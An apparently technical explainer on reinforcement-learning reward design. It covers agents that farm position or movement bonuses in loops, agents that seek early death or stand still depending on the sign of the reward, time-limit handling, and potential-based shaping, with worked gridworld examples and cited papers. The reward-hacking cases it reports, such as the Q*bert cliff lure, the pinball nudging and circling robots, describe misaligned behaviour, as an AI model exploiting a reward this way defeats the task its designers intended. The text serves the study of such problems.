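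Some evidence suggests that extra guidance, including extra rewards, can also bring an agent back to its intended task when the game score rewards something else. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents whose inputs are readable facts, such as the distance between two objects. Experts could remove misleading inputs and write extra rewards based on the same facts. In the Atari game Kangaroo, agents with this guidance reached a level-completion score of 100%.

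The catalogue *Specification Gaming Examples* lists similar loops in other games. In one, an agent playing Elevator Action stayed on the first floor and killed the first enemy over and over for a small reward. In another, a pinball agent nudged the table so that the ball kept rolling back and forth over a high-scoring switch.

### Position, movement and progress

Small differences in how an agent earns a position or movement bonus determine whether it can farm the bonus, meaning collect it repeatedly without doing the task. The table applies several versions to the lava gridworld, each with a bonus of 0.1 and γ = 0.99. For comparison, reaching the goal on the sixth move is worth 0.95 without any bonus.

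| The agent earns 0.1 for | How it can farm the bonus | Return from farming forever |
|---|---|---|
| Each step it spends in the second square | Go there and push against the wall | 10 |
| Each time it enters the second square | Step out and back in | 5.0 |
| Each move to a different square | Go back and forth between any two squares | 10 |
| Each move right | Step right and left | 5.0 |
| Each move right, with a loss of 0.1 for each move left | Going back and forth gains almost nothing | 0.05 |

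An agent can keep collecting a bonus for being in a certain place by staying there, without moving in a loop. A line-following robot in the catalogue, from Vamplew (2004), earned reward for being on the track. It could go forward, turn left or turn right, and it learned to reverse along a straight stretch by alternating its turns. It could then stay on the track without following the curve ahead. The fix was an additional reward for choosing the forward action.

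A position bonus may be harmless if the agent also collects it while doing the task. The robot in *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* gets a reward of 1 for every step on which its head camera can see the ball. It could earn this by standing still and looking at the ball, but it gets the same bonus, plus a reward for the ball's speed, if it keeps the ball in view while approaching and kicking. The bonus becomes a danger when the agent has to give it up to do the task, for example if the robot loses sight of the ball whenever it kicks.

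If the agent gets a position bonus only on arrival, it has a reason to leave and come back. The soccer robot was rewarded this way for touching the ball. Rewarding only the first arrival in each episode removes the loop, as long as the rewarded object does not reappear. In CoastRunners, the targets disappeared when the boat hit them but later reappeared, so the boat could collect the reward again.

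An agent rewarded for movement earns nothing by standing still, but it can keep collecting the bonus by travelling in circles. The Doom agent described earlier, which was rewarded for distance travelled, could have earned as much by running in a wide circle as by exploring over the same distance. Such a bonus helps only if the agent gains something from exploring that it can't get by circling, such as finding enemies to shoot.

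A bonus for progress is closest to what the designer usually wants, because it depends on direction. But an agent can still exploit it by moving in loops unless moving away subtracts as much reward as moving closer adds. The distance reward in Deadly Corridor does this, so an agent there can't gain reward by running back and forth, although it can still run to its death.

Alternatively, the designer can give the progress bonus only when the agent gets closer to the goal than at any earlier point in the episode. The total bonus then can't exceed the bonus for covering the starting distance once, however long the agent circles. Because the reward now depends on the agent's past and its current position, the agent needs to know the closest distance it has reached so far. Otherwise, the same step from the same place may earn a bonus on one occasion and nothing on another, and the agent can't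 detect why.

### Staying alive without doing the task

Circling is often a good way to stay alive, so a designer who looks mainly at deaths or crashes may mistake it for success. *Problem and Setup*, a hobbyist's log, describes a real robot that steered using a single camera image and its own recent actions. Its reward penalised collisions but included no incentive to go anywhere. The robot learned to drive in tight circles, which it could do forever if it had enough space. This was a perfect result under that reward, but the builder wanted something else and added a small penalty that grew the longer the robot went without driving straight.

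In a comparable case from Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments, the agent had to find the only gap in a line of lava. Early in training, agents with a bonus for getting closer to the goal died in 7.7% of episodes, compared with 22.5% for agents with no shaping. But in the final tests at the end of training, the agents with the bonus never reached the goal, while those with no shaping reached it 76% of the time. A designer who compared only the early death rates would have chosen the agents with the bonus.

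The bonus probably reduced deaths partly because it gave the agents future reward to lose before they had ever reached the goal. Even the smallest loop can earn up to 2.0 in future bonuses, which an agent loses if it dies, much as it would lose an alive bonus. The loop also keeps the agent on ground it has already crossed safely, whereas looking for the gap means going near the lava.

If the designer only wants the agent to survive, circling safely is not a failure. If circling carries some risk, the earlier break-even calculation applies. If the designer also wants the agent to complete a task, the designer needs to know how often it completes the task as well as how often it dies.

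When an agent repeats a loop, it can be unclear whether it has survived. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes an agent, trained by an evolutionary algorithm to play the Atari game Q*bert, that repeatedly lured an enemy into following it off a cliff. Each jump killed the agent but earned enough points for an extra life, so it survived indefinitely in the sense that the game never ended.

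## Why do some agents seek an early death and others merely stand still?

In most of the fatal examples so far, the agent died while pursuing a bonus. An agent can also learn to die when nothing dangerous carries a bonus, if it receives a negative reward for every step it stays alive. If the reward for each step is positive instead, the agent may stay alive and do nothing else. A designer can cause either result by adding the same number to every reward, which looks harmless.

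### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose a designer adds a constant k to the reward for each step. An episode that lasts T steps then gains

k + γk + … + γᵀ⁻¹k = k(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

Adding a constant to the reward at each step doesn't change which policy is best if all episodes last equally long, because every policy gains the same amount. If the agent can affect the length of an episode, a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short ones. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) likewise states that the constant is harmless when all possible paths from each state have the same length, but can change the best policy when some paths end sooner.

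In the lava gridworld, the agent can end an episode in two moves by entering the lava or in six by reaching the goal, or it can stay at the start forever. The table gives the returns at γ = 0.99.

| Constant added to every step | Into the lava | Safe route to the goal | Stay at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.60 | −0.80 | −30 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| +0.02 | 0.04 | 1.07 | 2.00 |

With −0.3 per step, the four extra moves on the safe route cost more than the goal is worth, so the agent does best to enter the lava. With +0.02 per step, it does best to stay where it is. Any positive constant above about 0.01 has that effect, although the goal is worth 1. (A later section covers the EarlyTerm environments, which test for this kind of problem.)

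The order changes because the penalty of 0.3 per step stops when the episode ends. According to *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard interface between agents and their environments, learning algorithms set the value after a terminal state to 0. If the agent kept losing 0.3 per step after reaching the goal or the lava, all three returns would fall by 30 and the safe route would still be best. A single extra penalty of 29.7 at the end of the episode would have the same effect.

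Adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged only if the agent can't affect the length of the episode or if the terminal state carries the offset too. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) overlooks this condition. It adds or subtracts 10 in two standard control tasks to make the rewards all positive or all negative, and states that, in theory, these offsets should not change the best policy. The paper's remedy, a deliberately low value for terminal states, discourages an agent from ending an episode early, but it would also discourage the agent from finishing a task whose completion ends the episode.

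### When dying costs less than living

Designers often subtract a constant on purpose, as a step penalty that encourages the agent to hurry. Suppose the penalty is c per step and the agent can't reach any goal. Living forever then costs c/(1 − γ), just as an alive bonus of c would be worth that much. Dying costs the death penalty D once. Dying at once is therefore better whenever

D < c/(1 − γ)

For c = 1 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 100, or 99 if the agent also incurs the step penalty on the fatal step. The distance to the nearest hazard doesn't change the threshold, because the agent incurs the same step penalties on the way there as anywhere else, and on arrival it faces the same choice between D and c/(1 − γ).

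The threshold is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. A higher discount factor makes fatal shortcuts less attractive when staying alive earns a reward, but it makes death more attractive under a step penalty, because the agent gives future penalties more weight.

The condition also applies to an agent that could reach a goal but has not yet found it, since its experience so far contains only penalties. Even a known goal may be too far away to be worth reaching. With a step penalty of 1 and γ = 0.99, a goal worth 100 that takes 50 steps to reach gives a return of about 22. If it takes 100 steps, the return is about −26, and the agent gets a higher return by dying if the death penalty is below 26. The same agent could therefore seek death in one part of a map and head for the goal in another.

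A coding error can create a step penalty. *PhySA* (2026) reused reward code from a simulated humanoid that earned an alive bonus while its height was at least 1.1 metres. The robot in *PhySA*, the Unitree G1, is only 0.793 metres tall by the same measure when it stands, so it never earned the bonus and lost 10 on every step, whatever it did. If a fall ends the episode, such a robot does best to fall immediately. If the episode continues, all policies lose the same amount, so the robot has no reason to stand. *PhySA* lowered the threshold to 0.61 metres, after which the bonus applied 94.1% of the time and training was no longer degenerate.

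Penalties can also undermine a safety rule that works by ending episodes. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), breaking a constraint raises the probability δ that the episode ends, and the algorithm multiplies the step's reward by 1 − δ. This shrinks penalties as well as rewards. For example, a robot with a task reward of 1 and a power penalty of 3 would get −2 on a step, but only −1 if it broke a constraint and δ rose to 0.5. The method avoids this problem by making every reward term zero or positive, so it rewards smooth, economical movement instead of penalizing jerky, wasteful movement.

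Another option is to keep the penalties and make sure the rewards exceed them. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), an AI agent ran a series of training experiments on a four-legged robot. In the early rounds, the penalties nearly cancelled the rewards for following commands. In the best run, the rewards clearly outweighed the penalties, and the best versions of the robot lasted until the time limit in more than 97% of episodes. The AI agent revised the training repeatedly, so the better balance may not be the only cause of this result.

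### A proof for an idealised agent

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a general version of this result. Their simplest agent has an exact model of its environment and always chooses the action with the highest expected discounted reward. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no observations or rewards and takes no actions.

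An action that is certain to kill this agent at once has a value of 0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent never takes such an action as long as some other action has a value above 0. If all rewards are negative, any action that might leave the agent alive has a value below 0, so it always takes a certainly fatal action when one is available. Shifting the usual reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore turns an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it.

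Whether an agent seeks death or stands still depends on the assumption that death is worth zero. Martin and colleagues show that an agent whose environment can stop behaves exactly like one that enters a permanent state with a reward of 0 at death, even if the designer never specifies that reward. A designer who models the state after death explicitly can give it another value, and can shift that value along with the other rewards.

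An agent has a reason to seek an early death only if staying alive earns it rewards below 0. If it can earn exactly 0 forever, it is indifferent between living and dying. Yoshida's survival reward, described earlier, is close to 0 when the agent is safe.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safeguard, because a highly capable agent would destroy itself once it was able to. They concede that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk. They also warn that their agents are too idealised for any computer to run, and that real ones may behave differently.

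A further proof concerns agents that must learn how dangerous their environment is. An agent with a single life never observes its own death. Each time it survives a risky step, it becomes more confident that the environment is safe, and its estimate of the risk on its path tends toward zero, whatever the true risk. Ordinary training in episodes avoids this problem because the learning algorithm records each death and starts again.

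### When the alive bonus crowds out the task

An alive bonus, a constant reward for each step the agent survives, is the obvious remedy for death-seeking, but it can be too large. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, tested three bonus sizes on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged figure. The figure received the bonus at every step until it fell. It also earned reward for moving forward and lost some for effort, unnecessary collisions and bending its joints close to their limits.

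Reda and colleagues used the TD3 learning algorithm to train the figure with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, ten times each with different random seeds. They left the bonus out of the test scores to compare the policies fairly. The default bonus of 1 did much better than either alternative. Without a bonus, the figure failed to discover a basic walking gait and fell forward. With a bonus of 5, it balanced on the spot without taking a step.

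They describe both failures as local optima, and the break-even formula from the earlier section shows why. Suppose stepping forward earns an extra 1 per step (an invented figure) and γ = 0.99 (the value they used). Stepping then earns more than standing only if the risk of falling is below about 1% per step with a bonus of 1, or about 0.2% with a bonus of 5. A beginner falls far more often than that, so the larger bonus teaches it to stand still. Walking is still the best policy, because a skilled walker that never falls would earn 6 per step with that bonus, against 5 for standing.

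Without a bonus for staying alive, a figure that stands still earns nothing. Lunging forward earns some reward immediately, and if the figure falls, it loses only the reward it would have earned by moving forward later, which is very little early in training.

The experiment doesn't show where between 1 and 5 the figure stops walking, and Reda and colleagues caution that other algorithms may respond differently. The way the agent controls its body also matters. In a separate test, agents that chose target angles for their joints instead of the forces on them got stuck standing still more easily, because they could hold a standing pose and collect the bonus with one fixed set of angles. Walker2D was affected most, and Reda and colleagues got round this by training it from more varied starting poses for the first 180,000 steps.

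More recently, *HuMBLE* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used a far larger survival bonus without this problem, training humanoid robots, including Boston Dynamics's Atlas, to move at a commanded speed and direction. The robots earned 30 per step for survival, but at most 5 each for matching the commanded velocity and turning rate. They still learned to walk, turn and, in the case of the Unitree G1, sprint. Zhang and colleagues included the survival reward to discourage early endings and to keep the total reward positive despite penalties for rough or wasteful movement.

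The robot receives the survival bonus of 30 per time step whether it stands or walks, so the bonus favours standing only if walking leads to more falls. A robot that stands still when told to walk at 1 metre per second earns about 0.1 of the possible 5 for velocity, so walking gains it about 4.9 per time step. At the discount factor used in training (γ = 0.99), a robot that falls loses 2,970 in future survival reward. Walking is therefore worthwhile if it causes fewer than about one fall every 600 time steps, or 12 seconds.

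An untrained robot would fail that test, but these robots had already learned to copy recorded human movement before they trained on arbitrary commands. That earlier training probably helped, but it wasn't essential. Zhang and colleagues also trained a comparison policy without human data, using a constant survival reward of a different size, and it learned to walk too. That policy had extra rewards for swinging its legs, and its range of commands widened only as it improved.

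### Learned rewards can favour survival or death

A learned reward can also contain a hidden alive bonus. In one common form of imitation learning, a classifier called a discriminator learns to tell an expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent earns more for steps that look like the expert's. If D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert, one popular reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and another is log D, which is never positive.

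*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that these formulas can matter more than anything the discriminator learns. The researchers fixed D at 0.5 for every step, which turned the first formula into a constant alive bonus. Without any demonstrations, an agent controlling Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, scored about a third as much as the expert and more than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly.

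The same formula can stop an agent from finishing a task. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with a start, a middle state and a goal. The expert goes straight to the goal, but the agent can step back from the middle to the start and repeat the first step. They calculate rewards of about 0.30 for the first step, 0.48 for the last and close to 0 for stepping back. At γ = 0.99, the direct route returns 0.77 and the route with one detour returns 1.06. The direct route would return more only if the first step earned less than about 2% as much as the last.

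An always-positive reward can lead an agent to prolong the episode instead of completing the task. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) call this *survival bias* in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*. They show that even with an ideal discriminator, which rewards only the expert's actions, the agent earns more by looping whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.62. An always-negative reward creates the opposite *termination bias*, in which the agent tries to end the episode as quickly as possible, whether or not that completes the task.

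Kostrikov and colleagues corrected both biases by learning a reward for terminal states. Their method adds an artificial state after the end of every episode, and the discriminator scores it like any other. If the expert's episodes end at a goal, the agent earns reward for ending its own. If the expert stays upright and the agent falls, the added state doesn't resemble the expert's behaviour, so the agent earns little reward there. A simulated robot arm failed to learn its task from 600 demonstrations when trained with the always-positive formula and no added state, but it learned quickly with the correction.

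But this method uses the same artificial state for every kind of ending, so the ending alone doesn't distinguish reaching a goal from a fatal accident. Jena and colleagues tested it on five MiniGrid tasks. In Empty and DoorKey, an episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal. In the other three, an episode can also end in failure, when the agent touches lava in DistShift or opens the wrong door in the other two. The table gives the success rate, as a percentage, over 60 test episodes, 20 for each of three training runs.

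| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always negative | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Constant negative, no demonstrations | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| Learned reward for the ended state | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| Neutral | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

The constant negative reward contains no information about the task, yet the agent trained on it solved Empty every time, because reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode early. In GoToDoor, where only one of the four doors is correct, the agent apparently just opened the nearest one.

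The best results came from what Jena and colleagues call a neutral reward, log D − log(1 − D), which is positive for steps that look like the expert's and negative for the rest. An agent that repeats a loop containing steps the expert would never take loses about as much reward on those steps as it gains on the others. However, Kostrikov and colleagues had found that this formula can still make agents end episodes early, because at the start of training the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's steps from the expert's and gives nearly all of them negative rewards. Jena and colleagues' proof assumes an ideal discriminator, and they didn't test tasks like Hopper, where the aim is to stay upright. The neutral reward is therefore a good choice for tasks with a goal to reach, but less clearly a good choice for tasks where the aim is to survive.

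Rewards learned from human comparisons have a related weakness. People compare two short clips of behaviour, and an algorithm finds rewards that explain their choices. If the clips are equally long, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change how well the rewards explain those choices. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) points out that this can make it arbitrary whether the learned rewards favour ending an episode or prolonging it.

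In small gridworlds without discounting, Knox and colleagues found that the agent's behaviour depended on the loop with the highest total reward. The best policy was to repeat that loop forever if its total was positive and to end the episode if it was negative. They compared using the learned function as a reward with taking the action it rated highest. Performance differed in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total reward correctly predicted the better method in 73 of those. Adding clips that continue past the end of an episode, with a reward of 0, reduced the arbitrary bias but did not remove it.

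### Why a time limit is not a death

Training episodes usually have a time limit, and software that records it as a death gives the agent false information. Many algorithms estimate a state's value as the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, set out the rule when the limit exists only for convenience in training:

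- after a true ending, the estimate is r
- after any other step, including the last one before a time limit, it is r + γv(s′)

Here r is the reward and v(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. For an agent that never dies and earns 1 per step with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, every state is worth 100. If the software treats the time limit as a death, the last step gets an estimate of 1, while the same situation earlier in the episode gets 100. An agent that can't observe how much time is left learns a misleading average of the two.

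Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper with the correct rule in episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million. Reda and colleagues confirmed the benefit with a different algorithm. The improvement was largest for two simulated robots that reached the time limit more often.

If the time limit is a real part of the task, Pardo and colleagues recommend telling the agent how much time remains. But an agent that knows the end is near has little future reward to lose by dying. In their Hopper experiment, it learned to throw itself forward in the last moments to gain distance, which would lead to a fall if the simulation continued. A designer who needs the robot intact afterwards should not train it this way without a penalty for ending in such a state. (Without the clock and without discounting, another agent learned to stay in place and collect the alive bonus.)

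Gymnasium's interface now reports true endings and time limits separately, but the designer still has to decide which events count as true endings. In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), a walking robot's episode ends as a time-out when it reaches the time limit or when the robot exceeds a joint-speed limit that the designers regard as a numerical safeguard. The robot therefore loses no future reward by exceeding the joint-speed limit, so the safeguard itself does not discourage it from doing so.

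Correcting how an agent handles a time limit can also reveal that the death penalty is too small. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 per step, with γ = 0.99, and its input includes the number of steps remaining, which is 50. If it treats the limit as the end, the discounted return for staying alive is about −39.5, so a death penalty of 60 keeps it alive. Once the designer corrects the estimate to include the step penalties that continue after the limit, the return for staying alive falls to −100 and the agent does better to die.

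## Which shaping rewards leave the best policy unchanged?

A constant added to every reward is harmless when every policy collects the same total from it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a much larger family of rewards with this property. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds this shaping reward for every move from s to s′:

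F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The shaping reward is the discounted potential of the state the agent enters minus the potential of the state it leaves. Ng and colleagues proved that adding this reward doesn't change which policies are optimal, whatever potentials the designer picks. This property is called *policy invariance*.

### Why the extra rewards cancel

This example returns to the lava gridworld, with γ = 0.9 and a potential that rises toward the goal, from 0.3 in the first column to 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 in the next three. The goal and the lava both have a potential of 0, for a reason explained below. The table shows the shaping reward along the safe route and the route into the lava.

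| Move | Safe route | Discounted | Into the lava | Discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.2400 | 0.24 | 0.2400 |
| 2 | −0.06 | −0.0540 | −0.60 | −0.5400 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.1701 | | |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.1312 | | |
| 5 | −0.12 | −0.0787 | | |
| 6 | −1.20 | −0.7086 | | |
| Total | | −0.3000 | | −0.3000 |

Both routes have the same total. Standing at the start forever, which loses 0.03 per step, also gives that total, as does stepping back and forth between the first two squares.

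The second square shows why. Entering it on the first move gains 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Leaving it on the second move loses 0.6, which one step of discounting reduces to 0.54, so the gain and the loss cancel. The same happens for every state between the first and the last. After N moves, only two terms remain:

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᴺ⁻¹Fₙ₋₁ = γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

(Here Fₙ₋₁ is the shaping reward on move N.) If the episode never ends and the potentials stay within fixed bounds, discounting shrinks the first term to 0. If the episode ends in a state with a potential of 0, that term is 0 already. In both cases,

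shaped return = true return − Φ(first state)

The agent can't change where it started, so shaping lowers the return of every policy by the same amount. The return for taking the safe route falls from 0.59 to 0.29, and the returns for entering the lava and standing still both fall from 0 to −0.30. The same argument applies from any state, so the best action in each state also stays the same.

This rules out profitable loops like those of the bicycle and the soccer robot, but a loop can still earn shaping reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out that single steps around a loop can have positive rewards. With negative potentials, a whole lap can also earn a positive total. If the start had a potential of −0.3, an agent standing there would earn 0.03 per step, or 0.3 in total, but every other policy would also gain 0.3.

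The shaping reward has to use the same discount factor γ that the agent learns with. Designers sometimes leave it out, according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024). At γ = 0.99, an agent that moves to a state with a potential of 100 and stays there should lose 1 per step, which over time cancels what it gained by arriving. Without γ, it loses nothing by staying and keeps the gain. The same omission explains the small return of 0.05 from stepping right and left in the earlier table of position and movement bonuses.

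### Why other forms carry no guarantee

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that no other kind of added reward leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment. For intuition, suppose a shaping reward has the same discounted total, T(s), from a state s onward, whatever the agent does next. A move from s to s′ must then earn T(s) − γT(s′), which is potential-based shaping with Φ = −T.

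Any other shaping reward must therefore favour one course of action over another from at least one state. Suppose it favours the first course by 0.2, while the task reward favours the second by 0.1. The combined reward then favours the first by 0.1, so the agent learns the wrong course.

The converse assumes no knowledge of how actions lead from state to state or what the task rewards are. A designer who knows more can use other bonuses safely. In the first version of the gridworld, the bonus of 0.1 for each move right is not potential-based if the agent keeps it after dying, but the safe route was still far better because the goal's reward was large enough. The break-even bonus calculated earlier gives the same kind of assurance, but the designer has to recalculate it whenever the risks or rewards change.

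*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of one particular task. A bonus that isn't potential-based may therefore be harmless, but the designer needs some other reason to believe so.

### What potential should death have?

In an episode that ends, the term γᴺΦ(last state) doesn't shrink to 0 by itself, and the agent's choices determine which state comes last. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a neighbouring state with a potential of 0, entering the first earns 1,000γ and entering the second earns 100 + 10γ. The agent should choose the second, but shaping makes it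 choose the first for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

The same mistake can make the best policy one that leads to death. Suppose the designer of the lava gridworld sets the goal's potential to 0 but forgets to do the same for the lava, whose potential stays at 0.9, the value for its column.

| Policy | True return | Shaped return, lava potential 0 | Shaped return, lava potential 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
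| Straight right, into the lava | 0 | −0.30 | 0.43 |
| Safe route to the goal | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Stay at the start | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

The forgotten potential amounts to a reward of 0.81 for dying. A negative potential at death would instead act as a hidden death penalty. The designer might want such a penalty, but it is easier to check as an explicit part of the original reward.

Grześ solves this by setting the potential to 0 wherever an episode ends, so the agent loses any potential it has built up on the last move. He had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward for the last move to 0, but he explains that this fails because the agent keeps the potential of the state just before the end. In the gridworld, it would keep 0.54 after discounting when it entered the lava and 0.71 when it reached the goal. The safe route would still have the higher return, but raising the potential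 of the second square from 0.6 to 1.5 would give the lava route the higher return.

The rule also explains why adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that adding c to every reward is equivalent to shaping with a constant potential of c/(γ − 1). For the penalty of 0.3 per step at γ = 0.99, that potential is 30. Setting the potential to 0 at the end of the episode would require an extra penalty of 29.7 on the last move, the same amount that restored the right policy in the previous section. Without that extra penalty, the agent gains by ending the episode early.

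Grześ and Müller and Kudenko also set the potential to 0 when an episode reaches a time limit. This works for a learner that treats the limit as a real ending. A learner that follows the rule of Pardo and colleagues adds the estimated value of the next state at the limit. Shaping has already lowered that estimate by the state's potential, so the shaping reward must keep the potential to cancel the reduction.

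Deadly Corridor shows how much the rule can matter for survival. Its reward for moving toward the vest is nearly potential-based, with the distance covered as the potential, but it leaves out γ and lets the agent keep the distance reward when it dies. The table repeats the earlier example, with its invented speeds and γ = 0.99, and adds the returns with both problems fixed.

| Policy | Distance reward as it stands | Distance reward in potential-based form |
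|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 |
| Dash and die halfway | 427 | −53 |
| Fight through, no vest reward | 412 | 0 |
| Fight through, 1,000 for the vest | 462 | 50 |

The agent no longer has a reason to dash, since the dash returns only the discounted death penalty. But without a reward for the vest, fighting through is now no better than standing still. Müller and Kudenko make the general point that the incentive to finish at a goal has to come from the original reward, because potential-based shaping can't create one.

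### Shaping as a starting guess

Many algorithms store a *Q-value* for each action in each state, an estimate of the return from taking that action and acting well afterwards. After each step, the Q-learning algorithm moves the stored value Q(s, a) a fraction of the way toward

r + γ × (the highest Q-value in the next state)

where r is the reward just received. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such learners. The first starts with all its Q-values at 0 and receives potential-based shaping. The second receives no shaping, but its Q-values start at Φ(s).

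Suppose both learners move right from the start of the gridworld, and each updates its estimate halfway to the target. The first learner receives a shaping reward of 0.24, so its estimate rises from 0 to 0.12. The second receives no reward, but its Q-values for the next square are already 0.6. Its target is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so its estimate rises from 0.30 to 0.42. Both estimates rise by 0.12, so they still differ by 0.30, the potential of the starting square.

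Wiewiora proved by induction that the two learners make equal changes to their Q-values if they have the same experiences. In any state, the two learners' Q-values differ by the same amount for every action. The usual ways of choosing an action depend only on the differences between Q-values in the same state, so the two learners behave identically.

Potential-based shaping is therefore equivalent to giving the agent a first guess about how good each state is. If the designer gives dangerous states a low potential, the agent starts by rating them as poor, but as it gains experience it gradually replaces that guess with estimates based on the original reward. Wiewiora suggests that where a table of Q-values is practical, the designer can enter the guesses as the table's initial values and leave the rewards unchanged.

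Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that if Q-values start too low, the time needed to find a goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Müller and Kudenko tested the role of starting values in a 25-by-25 gridworld, using the exact best return from each state as that state's potential. With this potential, the best action in a state earns a shaped reward of 0 and every other action earns less.

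Three agents had the same guarantee about the best policy but started with different Q-values. The agent whose values started at 0 learned quickly, while those whose values started at 1 or −1 had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps. If the values start at 1, every untried action looks better than the best action the agent has tried. If they start at −1, the first action the agent tries may look better than the rest even if it is poor.

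Müller and Kudenko show that adding a suitable constant to the potential can correct such a mismatch without changing the Q-values. But the potential of terminal states still has to be 0, so the constant can make every ending look attractive or unattractive early in training. Bahrpeyma also cautions against assuming that Wiewiora's result holds for neural networks, where changing one estimate can change many others.

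### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potential as the agent learns, for example by basing it on the agent's own improving estimates. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the best policy still doesn't change if the shaping reward uses each state's potential at the time the agent visits it:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

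Here t is the time the agent arrived in s and t′ the time it arrived in s′. The gain on entering a state and the loss on leaving it then use the same value of the potential, so they cancel as before. Suppose the second square has a potential of 0.6 when the agent arrives, and the designer raises it to 0.8 before the agent leaves. The agent must still lose only 0.6 on leaving. If it lost 0.8, visiting that square would leave it 0.18 worse off after discounting.

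The potential never has to converge, as Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated with random potentials that kept changing throughout training. But when the potential changes, Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and starting values no longer holds, because starting values can't reflect later changes.

Agents that learn from stored experiences can break this rule by accident. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating a stored step. If the software recalculates the new state's potential but keeps the old state's recorded potential, the terms no longer cancel and the proof doesn't apply. If it recalculates both with the current potential, the result is ordinary potential-based shaping, although the agent then learns from rewards that keep changing.

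In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) have a language model divide a task into subgoals and rate the agent's progress on the current one from 0 to 1. These ratings can be wrong, and using them as potentials would be a good way to limit the harm. The researchers state that even very wrong ratings can't change the best policy. In a check on a three-state problem, the best policy stayed the same even though some potentials were 20 times as large as the task reward.

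But their formula calculates the potential of both the old state and the new state using the old subgoal. When the agent completes a subgoal, the state it enters has a potential near 1. On the next move, the formula recalculates that state's potential using the next subgoal, and the result is perhaps near 0, so the agent loses almost nothing on leaving. It keeps most of the potential as a bonus for completing the subgoal, which can change the best policy. The check missed this because the three-state problem had no subgoals. Using the new subgoal for the new state would restore the cancellation.

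One of the check's tests also left the terminal state's potential at 1. The shaped return was 0.71 (0.9 − 1 + 0.81), whereas Grześ's rule would give −0.1. This did no harm because the episode could end only at the goal, but it might do harm in a task where the agent could also die.

### Turning advice into a potential

People usually find it easier to say which actions are good than to assign a potential to every state. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any such advice into potential-based shaping. The agent learns a second set of values, Φ(s, a), using the negative of the advice as its reward. Once these values settle, they satisfy

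Φ(s, a) = −advice + γΦ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the next action. Rearranging this gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advice. The shaping reward is then a difference of potentials and also equals the advice itself, which seems to offer the freedom of arbitrary bonuses with the safety of potentials.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found the flaw in the 2015 proof in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. The proof used the potential at the start of training, which was 0 for every action, instead of the current potential, which is not always 0. Shaping lowers the value of each action by that action's current potential. Because this potential depends on the action as well as the state, shaping can change which action looks best.

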